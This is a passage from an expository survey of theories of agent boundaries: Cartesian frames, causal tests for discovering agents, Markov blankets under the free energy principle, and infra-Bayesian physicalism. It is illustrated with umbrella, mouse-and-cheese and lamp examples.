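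If we add a third column to the four-row frame, in which a meteor strikes before the agent comes into existence, all four cells in that column contain the same world, m, because the agent never chooses whether to carry an umbrella. Every row now includes m, so the agent can ensure an event only if it includes m, and can prevent an event only if it excludes m. No event meets both conditions, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella.

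Garrabrant's remedy is an operation called assuming, which deletes columns. Assuming there is no meteor restores the four-row frame and all its controllables. A matching operation, called committing, deletes rows. An agent that can see the weather but has promised to ignore it keeps only "always carry" and "never carry", so it has the same frame as an agent without a window.

### Teams and players

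Shah uses a simple example to show how one set of worlds can have several frames. Two players each decide whether to press a button, and the only possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". The team's frame has two rows and one column, and the team controls whether the button gets pressed. In the first player's frame, her partner belongs to the environment, so there are two columns. If she presses, the result is "pressed" in both columns. If she doesn't, the result depends on her partner. She can therefore ensure "pressed" but cannot prevent it, so she doesn't control whether the button gets pressed.

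Garrabrant and colleagues call the player a subagent of the team. They use "externalizing" for the operation that moves part of an agent's choice into the environment. An agent can be a subagent at several levels. For example, a personal assistant may be a subagent of a sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department. Going from the team's frame to the players' frames can lose information. Shah points out that the two players' frames don't determine the team's, because each shows only that something in the environment can press the button, and that something might be a third person.

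The example of Ann, who looks out of the window and tells Ben about the weather, also has a team frame and a player frame. Suppose that Ann may be honest or may always say the opposite of what she sees. Together they have two options for Ann and four for Ben, which makes eight rows. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with the same worlds as one, and this leaves the four umbrella policies, so the team observes rain. In Ben's own frame, Ann's honesty belongs to the environment:

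| Ben | Rain, Ann honest | Rain, Ann lies | Sun, Ann honest | Sun, Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella |
| Never carry | none | none | none | none |
| Carry when told "rain" | umbrella | none | none | umbrella |
| Carry when told "sun" | none | umbrella | umbrella | none |

No row has an umbrella in both rain columns and in neither sun column, so Ben does not observe rain. But if he can assume that Ann always lies, the two columns where she is honest drop out. This leaves the four-row umbrella frame with its last two rows exchanged, and Ben observes rain as well as if he had looked. Garrabrant hopes that deriving inputs and outputs in this way will make a theory of agents depend less on exactly where one draws the boundary.

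Whether an agent observes something also depends on how much detail the worlds include. If they included whether Ann had lied, even the team would not observe rain by this definition, unless Ann also had the option of being honest if it rained and lying if it was sunny.

Externalizing can also represent time, which frames do not otherwise contain. Shah gives the example of a frame for a whole game of chess, with White's strategies as the rows. Black's first move is not observable, because White's first move cannot depend on Black's reply. Externalizing White's first move leaves an agent that chooses only White's later moves, and Black's first move is observable to that agent. Externalizing further moves gives a sequence of frames in which White controls less and observes more.

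### Splitting objects and factoring possibilities

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, written partly in response to Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, Garrabrant distinguishes two ways of separating an agent from its surroundings. A boundary, as he uses the word there, splits a set of objects into those inside and those outside. A frame factors the possible states of the world, so that each state combines one state of the agent with one state of the environment.

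Every boundary gives a frame, since a state of the world combines a state of the objects inside with a state of the objects outside. But some frames don't correspond to any boundary. Garrabrant's candidates for these include genes, memes and algorithms.

Consider an algorithm that runs on two computers, each of which displays 0 or 1, and suppose that these displays are all there is to the world. One can draw a boundary around the first computer, and then changing what it displays leaves the second display as it was. But one can also factor the four possible pairs of displays into the algorithm's answer and whether the second computer reverses it:

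| Algorithm's answer | Second computer agrees | Second computer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Both descriptions contain the same four worlds, but in this one, moving to another row changes both displays. Sorting the computers into inside and outside cannot produce this matrix, because agreement is a relation between the two displays, while a boundary would need a column for each state of one computer. Garrabrant holds that a factorization of this kind supplies all the counterfactuals. Choosing the frame therefore determines what else changes when the agent changes.

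Garrabrant usually prefers frames because the world is not already divided into objects. Dividing it into atoms or computers is one way of factoring its states, and it may be the wrong one. Critch accepted the distinction but wanted to keep using the word "boundary" for both operations, and Garrabrant agreed.

### Agency relative to a frame

Garrabrant assumes that there is an agent to describe. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system is an agent, and argue that the answer is also relative to a reference frame, by which they mean all the commitments an observer has to make before answering, including the boundary. They start from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues that requires an agent to have four properties, and argue that each property depends on a choice.

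An agent must first be distinct from its surroundings. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program that uses a neural network, the boundary might enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which boundary is chosen.

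An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. The results of causal tests for this depend on which variables the modeller includes.

The third property is having a goal, but any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing that, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits all behaviour equally well. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

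Finally, an agent must adapt to what it observes. "Carry only in rain" is adaptive if any change in behaviour counts, but not if one regards it as a fixed rule that always gives the same action for the same observation.

The argument about goals is the most convincing of the four, because it rests on a mathematical fact about how little we can infer about goals from behaviour. The argument about boundaries is weaker, because a person with a stick and a person without one may be two different systems, and people who discuss different systems aren't disagreeing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case does not rest on boundaries alone. They also call several of the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is plausible, not that all are equally good.

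Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically or proved their main claim. In physics, speed is relative to a frame, but there are rules for converting it from one frame to another. Garrabrant's operations do something similar for boundaries, but Abel and colleagues offer nothing comparable for the other three commitments.

Swapping actions and observations turns an agent into an environment. Cartesian frames have the same symmetry, because swapping rows and columns swaps the agent and the environment. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues measure an agent's empowerment, which is its capacity to influence what it later observes, and its plasticity, which is the capacity of its observations to influence what it does. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's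 plasticity. They also speculate that a system is an agent exactly when it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By their theorem, the environment of any such agent would then also be an agent.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats this symmetry as a defect and argues that a satisfactory model of agency needs an explicit asymmetry. It proposes putting the boundary inside the system, between a higher level with discrete states and a lower level with continuous states, which includes both the agent's body and the environment. This gives the two sides different roles, but a defender of frames could reply that separating a system into levels is also a choice of description.

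### Memory outside the boundary

The boundary may also move during an agent's life. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. An agent can also keep some of its memory in the environment, which further complicates the boundary.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. For example, if a reader folds the corner of a page whenever she stops, she can infer from a folded corner that she has already seen the page unfolded. The paper proves that if a history has at least two observations and includes an artifact, one can drop an observation without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.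 This makes no difference to an agent like AIXI, whose policy takes the whole history as input, but it can help an agent with limited memory.

In experiments by Martin and colleagues, learning programs searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and saw at most the nine cells around them. Some programs could also see a path marking the shortest route. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more total reward with the path than one with 64 weights per action did without it. Martin and colleagues conclude that the smaller program had externalized memory. But the path also shows the way to the goal, so the gain may come as much from guidance as from memory. In another experiment, the path forms during the interaction, more like a trail of breadcrumbs, and they report evidence of the effect there too.

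Martin and colleagues count the path as part of the environment, but one could draw the boundary around the program and the path together. Replacing the policy would then mean replacing the path too, whereas with their boundary a new policy can use the path that the old one left.

### Free choice among the rows

Cartesian frames assume that the agent can freely choose among its rows. Shah concludes that the theory cannot apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which the state of the world at one moment determines everything that follows. A frame must have a world in every cell, but a deterministic world has only one history.

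This is the same problem Emmy faces. A matrix with $5 in one row and $10 in the other would make the five-and-ten problem easy, but the agent has to work out for itself what belongs in the row it will not choose. The example of the two computers shows that the set of possible worlds does not determine that row, since two matrices with the same four worlds differ in what would happen if the algorithm gave another answer.

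Garrabrant states the assumption openly in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, where he describes a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of possible worlds. He says that the theory is about what an agent could do, and that facts about what it actually does might come later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their starting point with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. It is reasonable to study options separately from where they come from, but as a result the theory lets Emmy state her problem clearly without giving her a way to solve it.

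### Which frame to use

The theory also places no limit on what can be an agent. Shah describes a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. He picked this example because the atmosphere meets the definition even though nobody should model it as an agent. He also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

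Whether an agent chose well can depend on the choice of frame. Suppose Ann lies half the time and Ben can't tell when. If the chance of rain is 0.3 as before, following her report and doing the opposite are each worth 6.85 to Ben. Never carrying the umbrella is worth 7.0, so that is his best policy, and in his own frame he has made no mistake. In the team's frame, never carrying it is 1.8 short of the 8.8 the pair could have had.

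Defenders of the view answer that one should use whichever frame is most useful. Abel and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that certain systems are most usefully understood as agents. They suggest defining usefulness more precisely by how well a frame predicts or explains, and leave the comparison of such principles to future research. Garrabrant expects frames built around things like memes and algorithms to become more predictive than frames built around physical organisms. He also hopes to find features of agency that do not depend much on the description. One such feature is that an agent cannot control what it observes, which holds in every frame with at least one possible environment.

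Usefulness is a good guide to choosing the boundary in the case of Ann and Ben. Someone advising Ben should use Ben's frame, while someone deciding whether to hire the pair should use the team's. Usefulness helps less when the purpose depends on where the agent is. In *PreDCA*, for example, the AI system has to find its user before it can tell what would be useful to that person.

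## The view that causal experiments find the boundary

The AI system in *PreDCA* needs a test for agents to find its user, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose one in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

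The firm and the rock may both be doing the best possible thing in their current circumstances, so watching them isn't enough to tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues make this point against an earlier definition by Orseau, McGill and Legg, under which a system is an agent if an objective helps describe its behaviour briefly. The rock might meet that definition by accident, and a system with only two possible behaviours might fail it because the description of either behaviour is already too short for an objective to shorten.

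### Policies as nodes in a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. To find the arrows, an experimenter intervenes on a variable, setting it by force, and sees what else changes. Turning a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't bring on a storm, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather, even though the needle usually matches the weather.

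In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph has three variables, the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U, with arrows from D to X and from X to U.

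Kenton and colleagues then add a second node for each variable, called its mechanism, which represents how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, which an experimenter can now observe or set.

Work on causality often assumes that mechanisms don't affect one another. The law relating altitude to temperature, for instance, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because an agent's policy depends on how the rest of the world works.

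The experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways. If she pushes the mouse to the left on one occasion, only X changes, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. If she salts the ice before every trial, she changes the mechanism of X, and the mouse can learn about the change and adopt another policy.

### Finding the decision and the utility

The experimenter first draws the arrows. For each pair of nodes, she varies one and holds every node outside the pair fixed. If the second node changes, she draws an arrow. The table gives the results for a mouse that has learned the conditions and makes the better choice.

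| Chance of reaching the chosen square | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Moving the cheese or changing the ice changes the mouse's policy, so the mechanisms for the cheese and the ice each have an arrow to the policy. Making the mouse follow a different policy changes neither the ice nor the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

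The mouse responds to the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting cheese. To show this, the experimenter cuts the link between X and U, for instance by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. U has no outgoing link for her to cut in the same way, so the policy still responds to where the cheese is. Finally, she cuts the link between D and X. The mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, so moving the cheese doesn't change the policy either.

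Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions. V's mechanism must still respond to W's when W no longer affects other variables, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects other variables. V is then a decision and W is a utility. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from the cheese's mechanism to the policy, so D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is neither. If terminal arrows connect several decisions and utilities, the procedure assigns them all to the same agent.

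This also gives a boundary, since any ordinary arrows into a decision carry the agent's observations and the decision is its action. To substitute a policy, one sets the policy node directly. Under the original conditions, U(B, π) is 0.70 for the policy "go right" and 0.30 for the policy "go left".

The extra nodes can reveal influence that the ordinary graph leaves out. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommendation system that gets utility from the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of from actual clicks. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe because the system seemed to have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. The ordinary graph does not show how the engineers obtained the model.

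### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every decision, utility and agent correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by causal paths, and no two agents share a utility.
- Every agent chooses optimally, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
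- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem relies heavily on the fourth assumption, that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows. The procedure uses these arrows to identify decisions, so the theorem cannot show that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. That is Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, and it needs support from examples like the firm and the rock.

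The assumption of optimal choice also implies that agents notice what the experimenter has done. A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved will behave like the rock, so a failure to adapt doesn't prove there is no agent.

Agents may not need to be perfect for experiments of this kind to work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses a similar experiment to identify the causal structure of an agent's surroundings. In its example, researchers can't see the diseases that a doctor is treating, but they can change how common the diseases are and watch how the doctor's treatment policy changes. In the paper's simulations, agents could pick the worse of two options whenever the loss was small enough. The method identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the permitted loss was fairly large. However, researchers using the method must already know which variable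 is the agent's decision, so this is only indirect support for using experiments to find agents.

Breaking the first assumption does cause mistakes. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that share a utility function, where the robot has to learn what the human wants by watching. The procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Similarly, if Ann and Ben both cared only about whether Ben had his umbrella in the rain, it would always identify the team as the agent.

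The procedure can also miss an agent entirely if the agent's choice affects its own utility only because someone else anticipates its policy. In the game between Player 1 and Player 2, the instruction that Player 1 never used affected Player 1's utility only because Player 2 anticipated it.

### Boundaries from statistics

A Markov blanket is a boundary that one can look for without intervening. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea to identify the variables that matter for inferring the values of others. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the definition that researchers use for boundaries. If i is the state of the inside, e the state of the outside and b the state of the blanket, then

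$$P(i,e\mid b)=P(i\mid b)\,P(e\mid b)$$

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by learning about the inside. Suppose that Ann reports the weather correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that Ben carries his umbrella exactly when she says "rain". If the chance of rain is 0.3, seeing Ben with an umbrella raises it to about 0.63. But for anyone who has heard Ann say "rain", the chance is already about 0.63, and seeing Ben's umbrella doesn't change it. Ann's report is therefore a Markov blanket between Ben and the weather.

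Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living systems maintain themselves by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. A brain's blanket consists of the sensory receptors and the muscles, and a bacillus's includes the cell membrane. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* divides a blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not cause, and active states, which the outside does not cause. These resemble observations and actions. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that smaller systems with blankets can assemble into a larger one with its own blanket.

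In the dualist model, the whole history of actions and observations is a Markov blanket as long as the agent and environment have no other connection, but the latest observation alone usually isn't. Suppose someone sees that it is raining and draws the curtains. She now sees only a curtain, but her memory still carries information about the weather, so agent and environment are not independent given what she currently senses.

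This is a problem for the traditional form of the theory, which *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines. That form requires independence between the states of a system that has settled into a steady pattern, without reference to its history. The paper points out that the intuitions behind the theory came from graphs without feedback, where one can identify a blanket from the arrows. In the example of the curtains, no arrow connects the woman's memory directly to the weather, but the two are still dependent.

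Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, criticise the mathematics of Friston's early version. They disagree with him about which states may influence one another in a system with a blanket, and in what sense the inside then makes inferences about the outside. If the mathematics doesn't establish that the inside makes such inferences, finding a blanket is not enough to show that something inside perceives and acts. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of the criticisms are correct but that none undermines the principle.

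Raja and colleagues had argued that some interesting systems have no blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds with work suggesting that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gets more dimensions. These blankets are "soft", meaning they let some dependence through, and an index measures how far each one is from a strict blanket. If almost every large system has a blanket, the free energy principle can apply widely, but blankets are less useful for finding agents, because many systems that nobody would call agents will have them too, perhaps including the rock in the pipe.

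### Blankets in models and in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that researchers have confused two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for a scientist making inferences with a model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an environment and an agent that makes its own inferences. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics justifies only the first idea, and that the second needs further philosophical premises. For example, Ann's report is a blanket in a model of Ben and the weather, but it is not the physical boundary of Ben's body.

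*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that there is only one idea, which takes different forms in the mathematics of static inference and of systems that change over time. That may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't explain which of a system's many Markov blankets is its boundary. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the distinction but places the two ideas on a continuum, with useful positions between them.

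Supporters of the free energy principle disagree about how real the boundary is. *Multiscale integration* describes a blanket as what separates a thing from everything else, as a membrane does for a cell. But *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls a blanket's boundaries "essentially relative and variable" and holds that an organism has blankets within blankets. On that reading, the statistical view is close to Garrabrant's, because someone still has to choose among the boundaries.

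The commentary *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that a system has to represent its own boundary, as well as the world, to work out by experiment what its actions do. It concludes that the Markov blanket is therefore "in the eye of the beholder".

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket's path over time, which cover everything that goes in and comes out. Two objects with different insides have the same type if their blankets behave alike, much as two programs can compute the same policy. But the definition is relative to an environment. In a place where it always rains, "always carry an umbrella" and "carry an umbrella only in rain" would produce the same statistics, and we could tell the policies apart only if the weather changed.

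### Choosing the variables

Causal experiments also need somebody to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues show what difference this makes with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who include different variables get different results:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
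| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the blueprint variable is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision instead, because its makers would have built a different one for a different temperature scale. If the correctness variable is left out, the designer seems to want a certain thermometer for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable and say that a choice of variables is a frame, in which some things are decisions and others are not.

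The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. In one common design for learning programs, a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to pick an action. A detailed graph contains two agents, because the actor's goal is a high score from the critic and the critic's goal is accurate prediction. A coarser graph of the same program contains only one agent.

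The modeller must also say which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the procedure for needing these labels and for giving only a yes-or-no answer. It proposes a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a post announcing the paper that introduced the procedure, a reader objects that applying the test to a physical system requires knowing in advance what counts as a policy. The reader asks whether a spinal reflex would count as one.

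One of the paper's authors answers that repetition can supply the labels. Suppose a gambler picks a slot machine, sees what it pays, and picks again. His policy in the second round depends on the first payment, which depended on the machine's odds. If the graph leaves out the first pick and payment, an arrow runs directly from the odds to his second policy. Merging the two rounds into one then makes the odds and the policy mechanisms, and the picks and payments ordinary variables.

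Roman Leventov, another commenter, replies that people can change their policy after a single event and that others can anticipate the change. In such cases, one can't separate policies from ordinary events by assuming that policies stay fixed during a round.

The experiments show something that the choice of variables doesn't settle. Given D, X and U, they show that the mouse adapts to the cheese, which a clockwork mouse might not do. But they can only place the boundary between variables that someone has already picked out. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, says in the same discussion that its main value is to clarify concepts, and that whether the experiment is possible in principle matters more than whether anyone can run it.

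### A policy that has stopped changing

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for a learning program whose training is over. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the finished policy generally doesn't.

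Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the online discussion, one of them treats the spinal reflex in the same way. He argues that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in another world, so evolution made the decision. He contrasts such systems with "proper agents" like humans, who can adapt without evolving again, but says that his thoughts on them are only half developed.

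Leventov objects that most people think of an agent as a physical system, and that a thermostat plus the history of its design is a strange physical system. This combination is also a poor guide to where the boundary lies, because someone who wants to know what a thermostat is doing in a room would have to count engineers who may have died years ago as part of the system.

Whether a system adapts also depends on how long a period its policy covers. The mouse's policy in Kenton and colleagues' graph covers only one trial. Over its whole life, the mouse may follow one fixed policy, such as "try both sides, then keep going where the cheese turned up more often", like the player who counts heads in the guessing game. Moving the cheese doesn't change that policy, so in a graph with a single node for the mouse's whole life, the mouse would fail the test just as the thermostat does.

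Policy substitution doesn't require the system to adapt. One can replace a thermostat's rule "heat when the room is cold" with "heat when the room is hot" and compare the resulting temperatures, even though the thermostat would never have changed its rule by itself.

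## The view that an agent is a program running in the physical world

To replace a thermostat's rule, one has to know which part of the world follows the rule. On the views discussed so far, someone has to specify that part. Kosoy and Appel instead define an agent as a program that takes a history and returns an action, and they place its boundary wherever the physical world runs that program. The inputs it runs on are the agent's observations, and its outputs are the agent's actions. The boundary doesn't have to be a line in space, and the same program may run in several places at once.

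The theory was originally called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy has since renamed it "formal computational realism" and says one could even read it as a rejection of physicalism, because in it a description of physics is meaningless without beliefs about what programs compute.

### Beliefs about programs and physics

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about what every program outputs and what state the physical world is in. Kosoy and Appel call an assignment of outputs to every program under consideration a computational universe, and write Γ for the set of all computational universes. A program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63 in some of them and 42 in others. Most computational universes assign the wrong output to some program, but an agent with limited time can't work out which ones do. They also assign outputs to programs that never stop and so never output anything. Kosoy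 explained in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview with Filan about the theory, that this does no harm because the agent never gets evidence about those outputs.

The set of possible physical states is Φ, where a state can be a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

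The agent needs a joint belief about physics and computation because the two are linked. If a working computer runs a program, the number on the screen is the program's output. An agent can know that the two match without knowing the number.

In the umbrella example, suppose the only program of interest is the agent's own, G, which takes "rain" or "sun" as input and returns "carry" or "leave". Then Γ has four elements, which are the four policies in the original table. Φ also has four elements, one for each combination of the weather and whether the agent carries the umbrella. The hypothesis is that it rains with probability 0.3, and that the agent carries the umbrella exactly when G returns "carry" for that day's weather.

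Unlike a dualist hypothesis, this hypothesis contains no bridge rule that makes it longer. Instead, the agent looks for its own source code in the world that the hypothesis describes. (A program can obtain its own code by a standard trick called quining.) In the interview, Kosoy gives the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with the input "red room", and compares the case where the program outputs "lift the left hand" with the case where it outputs "lift the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

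The theory depends only on whether the program runs on a given input, so the number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy doubts that there is a definite number of copies. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say how many there are when one machine computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

### Judging a belief by its worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian agent uses only one. It treats no distribution in the set as likelier than another, and it judges each option by the worst expected result that any of them gives.

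If the umbrella carrier must decide without seeing the weather and the chance of rain is 0.3, she does best never to carry the umbrella. But she may know only that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.5. Both policies do worst at 0.5, where never carrying is worth 5 and always carrying is worth 6.5, so if she chooses by the worst case, she carries the umbrella. Uncertainty without a definite probability is called Knightian uncertainty.

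The theory needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. To ask what the world would be like if a program returned 1 instead of 0, an agent needs a belief that still allows both outputs. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the construction degenerates and implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

An agent must also have Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, which is how the theory avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent keeps the distributions in which its program outputs "take the $10" and looks at the outcome in those distributions.

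Two conventions matter for the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so the worst case is the largest expected loss. They also allow the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1, and call the result a contribution. This lets them delete possibilities from a distribution without rescaling the rest. If Θ is a set of contributions and f is a loss function, then

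$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)\,f(x)$$

### Which programs the world runs

According to Kosoy and Appel, the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. This test gives a probability when the difference is only partial.

Suppose that a box has a lamp that shows red or green, and that a certain program outputs either 0 or 1, though we don't know which. The hypothesis says how likely each colour is for each output:

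| Lamp | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller number in each row, which is 0.7. A box could produce these numbers if, with probability 0.7, it doesn't run the program and shows red with probability 5/7. With probability 0.3, it runs the program and shows red if the output is 0 and green if it is 1. The total probability of red is then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the output is 0, and 0.5 if it is 1, which matches the hypothesis.

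No mechanism that fits the table can ignore the program more than 70% of the time, so the probability that the box doesn't run the program is at most 0.7. If the two columns were identical, the overlap would be 1 and the box might never run the program. If the lamp were always red for 0 and always green for 1, the overlap would be zero and the box would certainly run it.

With many programs, a yes or no for each one isn't enough, because the physical facts might determine only part of an output or only a relation between two outputs. Kosoy and Appel therefore use a set α, which contains every computational universe consistent with the physical facts. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates this with multiplication. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, then something in the world has computed it. If it is 16 in one member and 42 in another, then nothing in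 the world depends on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

In the umbrella example, suppose the physical state is "rain, umbrella". The policies compatible with it are "always carry" and "carry only in rain", so these make up α. They agree on what G returns for rain but not for sun. The world has therefore run G on "rain" but not on "sun", which is what it means in this theory for the agent to have seen rain.

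The bridge transform, written Br, turns a belief about outputs and physics into a belief that also covers α. Let el Γ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which the computational universe y is a member of α. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it gives weight only to triples (y, α, x) with (y, α) in el Γ, and if, for every function s from Γ to Γ,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_{*}\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta$$

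The formula is read from right to left. First, s rewrites the outputs y, leaving α and the physical state x unchanged. The next step deletes any case in which the rewritten outputs are no longer in α, and the last step drops α. The original hypothesis must allow whatever remains. This means that changing the outputs physics has left open must never produce a result that the hypothesis rules out.

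This gives the right answer for the lamp. Suppose the output is 0 and some of the probability is labelled "not run", meaning that α contains both outputs. Let s change every output to 1. The "not run" part remains after the deletion, and it cannot exceed the probabilities for output 1, which are 0.5 for red and 0.5 for green. So at most 0.5 of the 0.8 on red can be labelled "not run", along with all of the 0.2 on green, which again gives a total of 0.7.

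The result also depends on what the physical description includes. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be wired to show the program's output or its opposite. The box runs the program either way, but if the physical state records only the colour and not the wiring, red has a probability of one half whatever the output is, and the transform no longer shows that anything ran. Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and average afterwards, which prevents this loss of information between rival hypotheses, but information can still be lost within a single hypothesis.

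They justify the definition mainly by its pleasing mathematical properties. For example, a more detailed description of the physics can reveal more running programs but never fewer. A computational universe is a list of separate programs with their outputs, but the functions s can scramble the entire list in any way. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a simple agent in a quantum world, calls this somewhat unnatural.

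Whether a program is running may also depend on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis asserts that some program outputs 0, the transform always counts that fact as physically settled. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this might be correct because the agent is part of the world, so any fact it has learned is physically recorded somewhere. They list the question for further research. Until it is answered, the theory has not fully ruled out the view that the boundary is a choice of description.

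### Running a different policy

To substitute a policy π for the agent's own, one takes the belief that the bridge transform produces, keeps only the possibilities in which the agent's program behaves like π, and finds the largest expected loss among them. In the notation U(B, π), the program's source code specifies the boundary B, and high utility corresponds to low loss.

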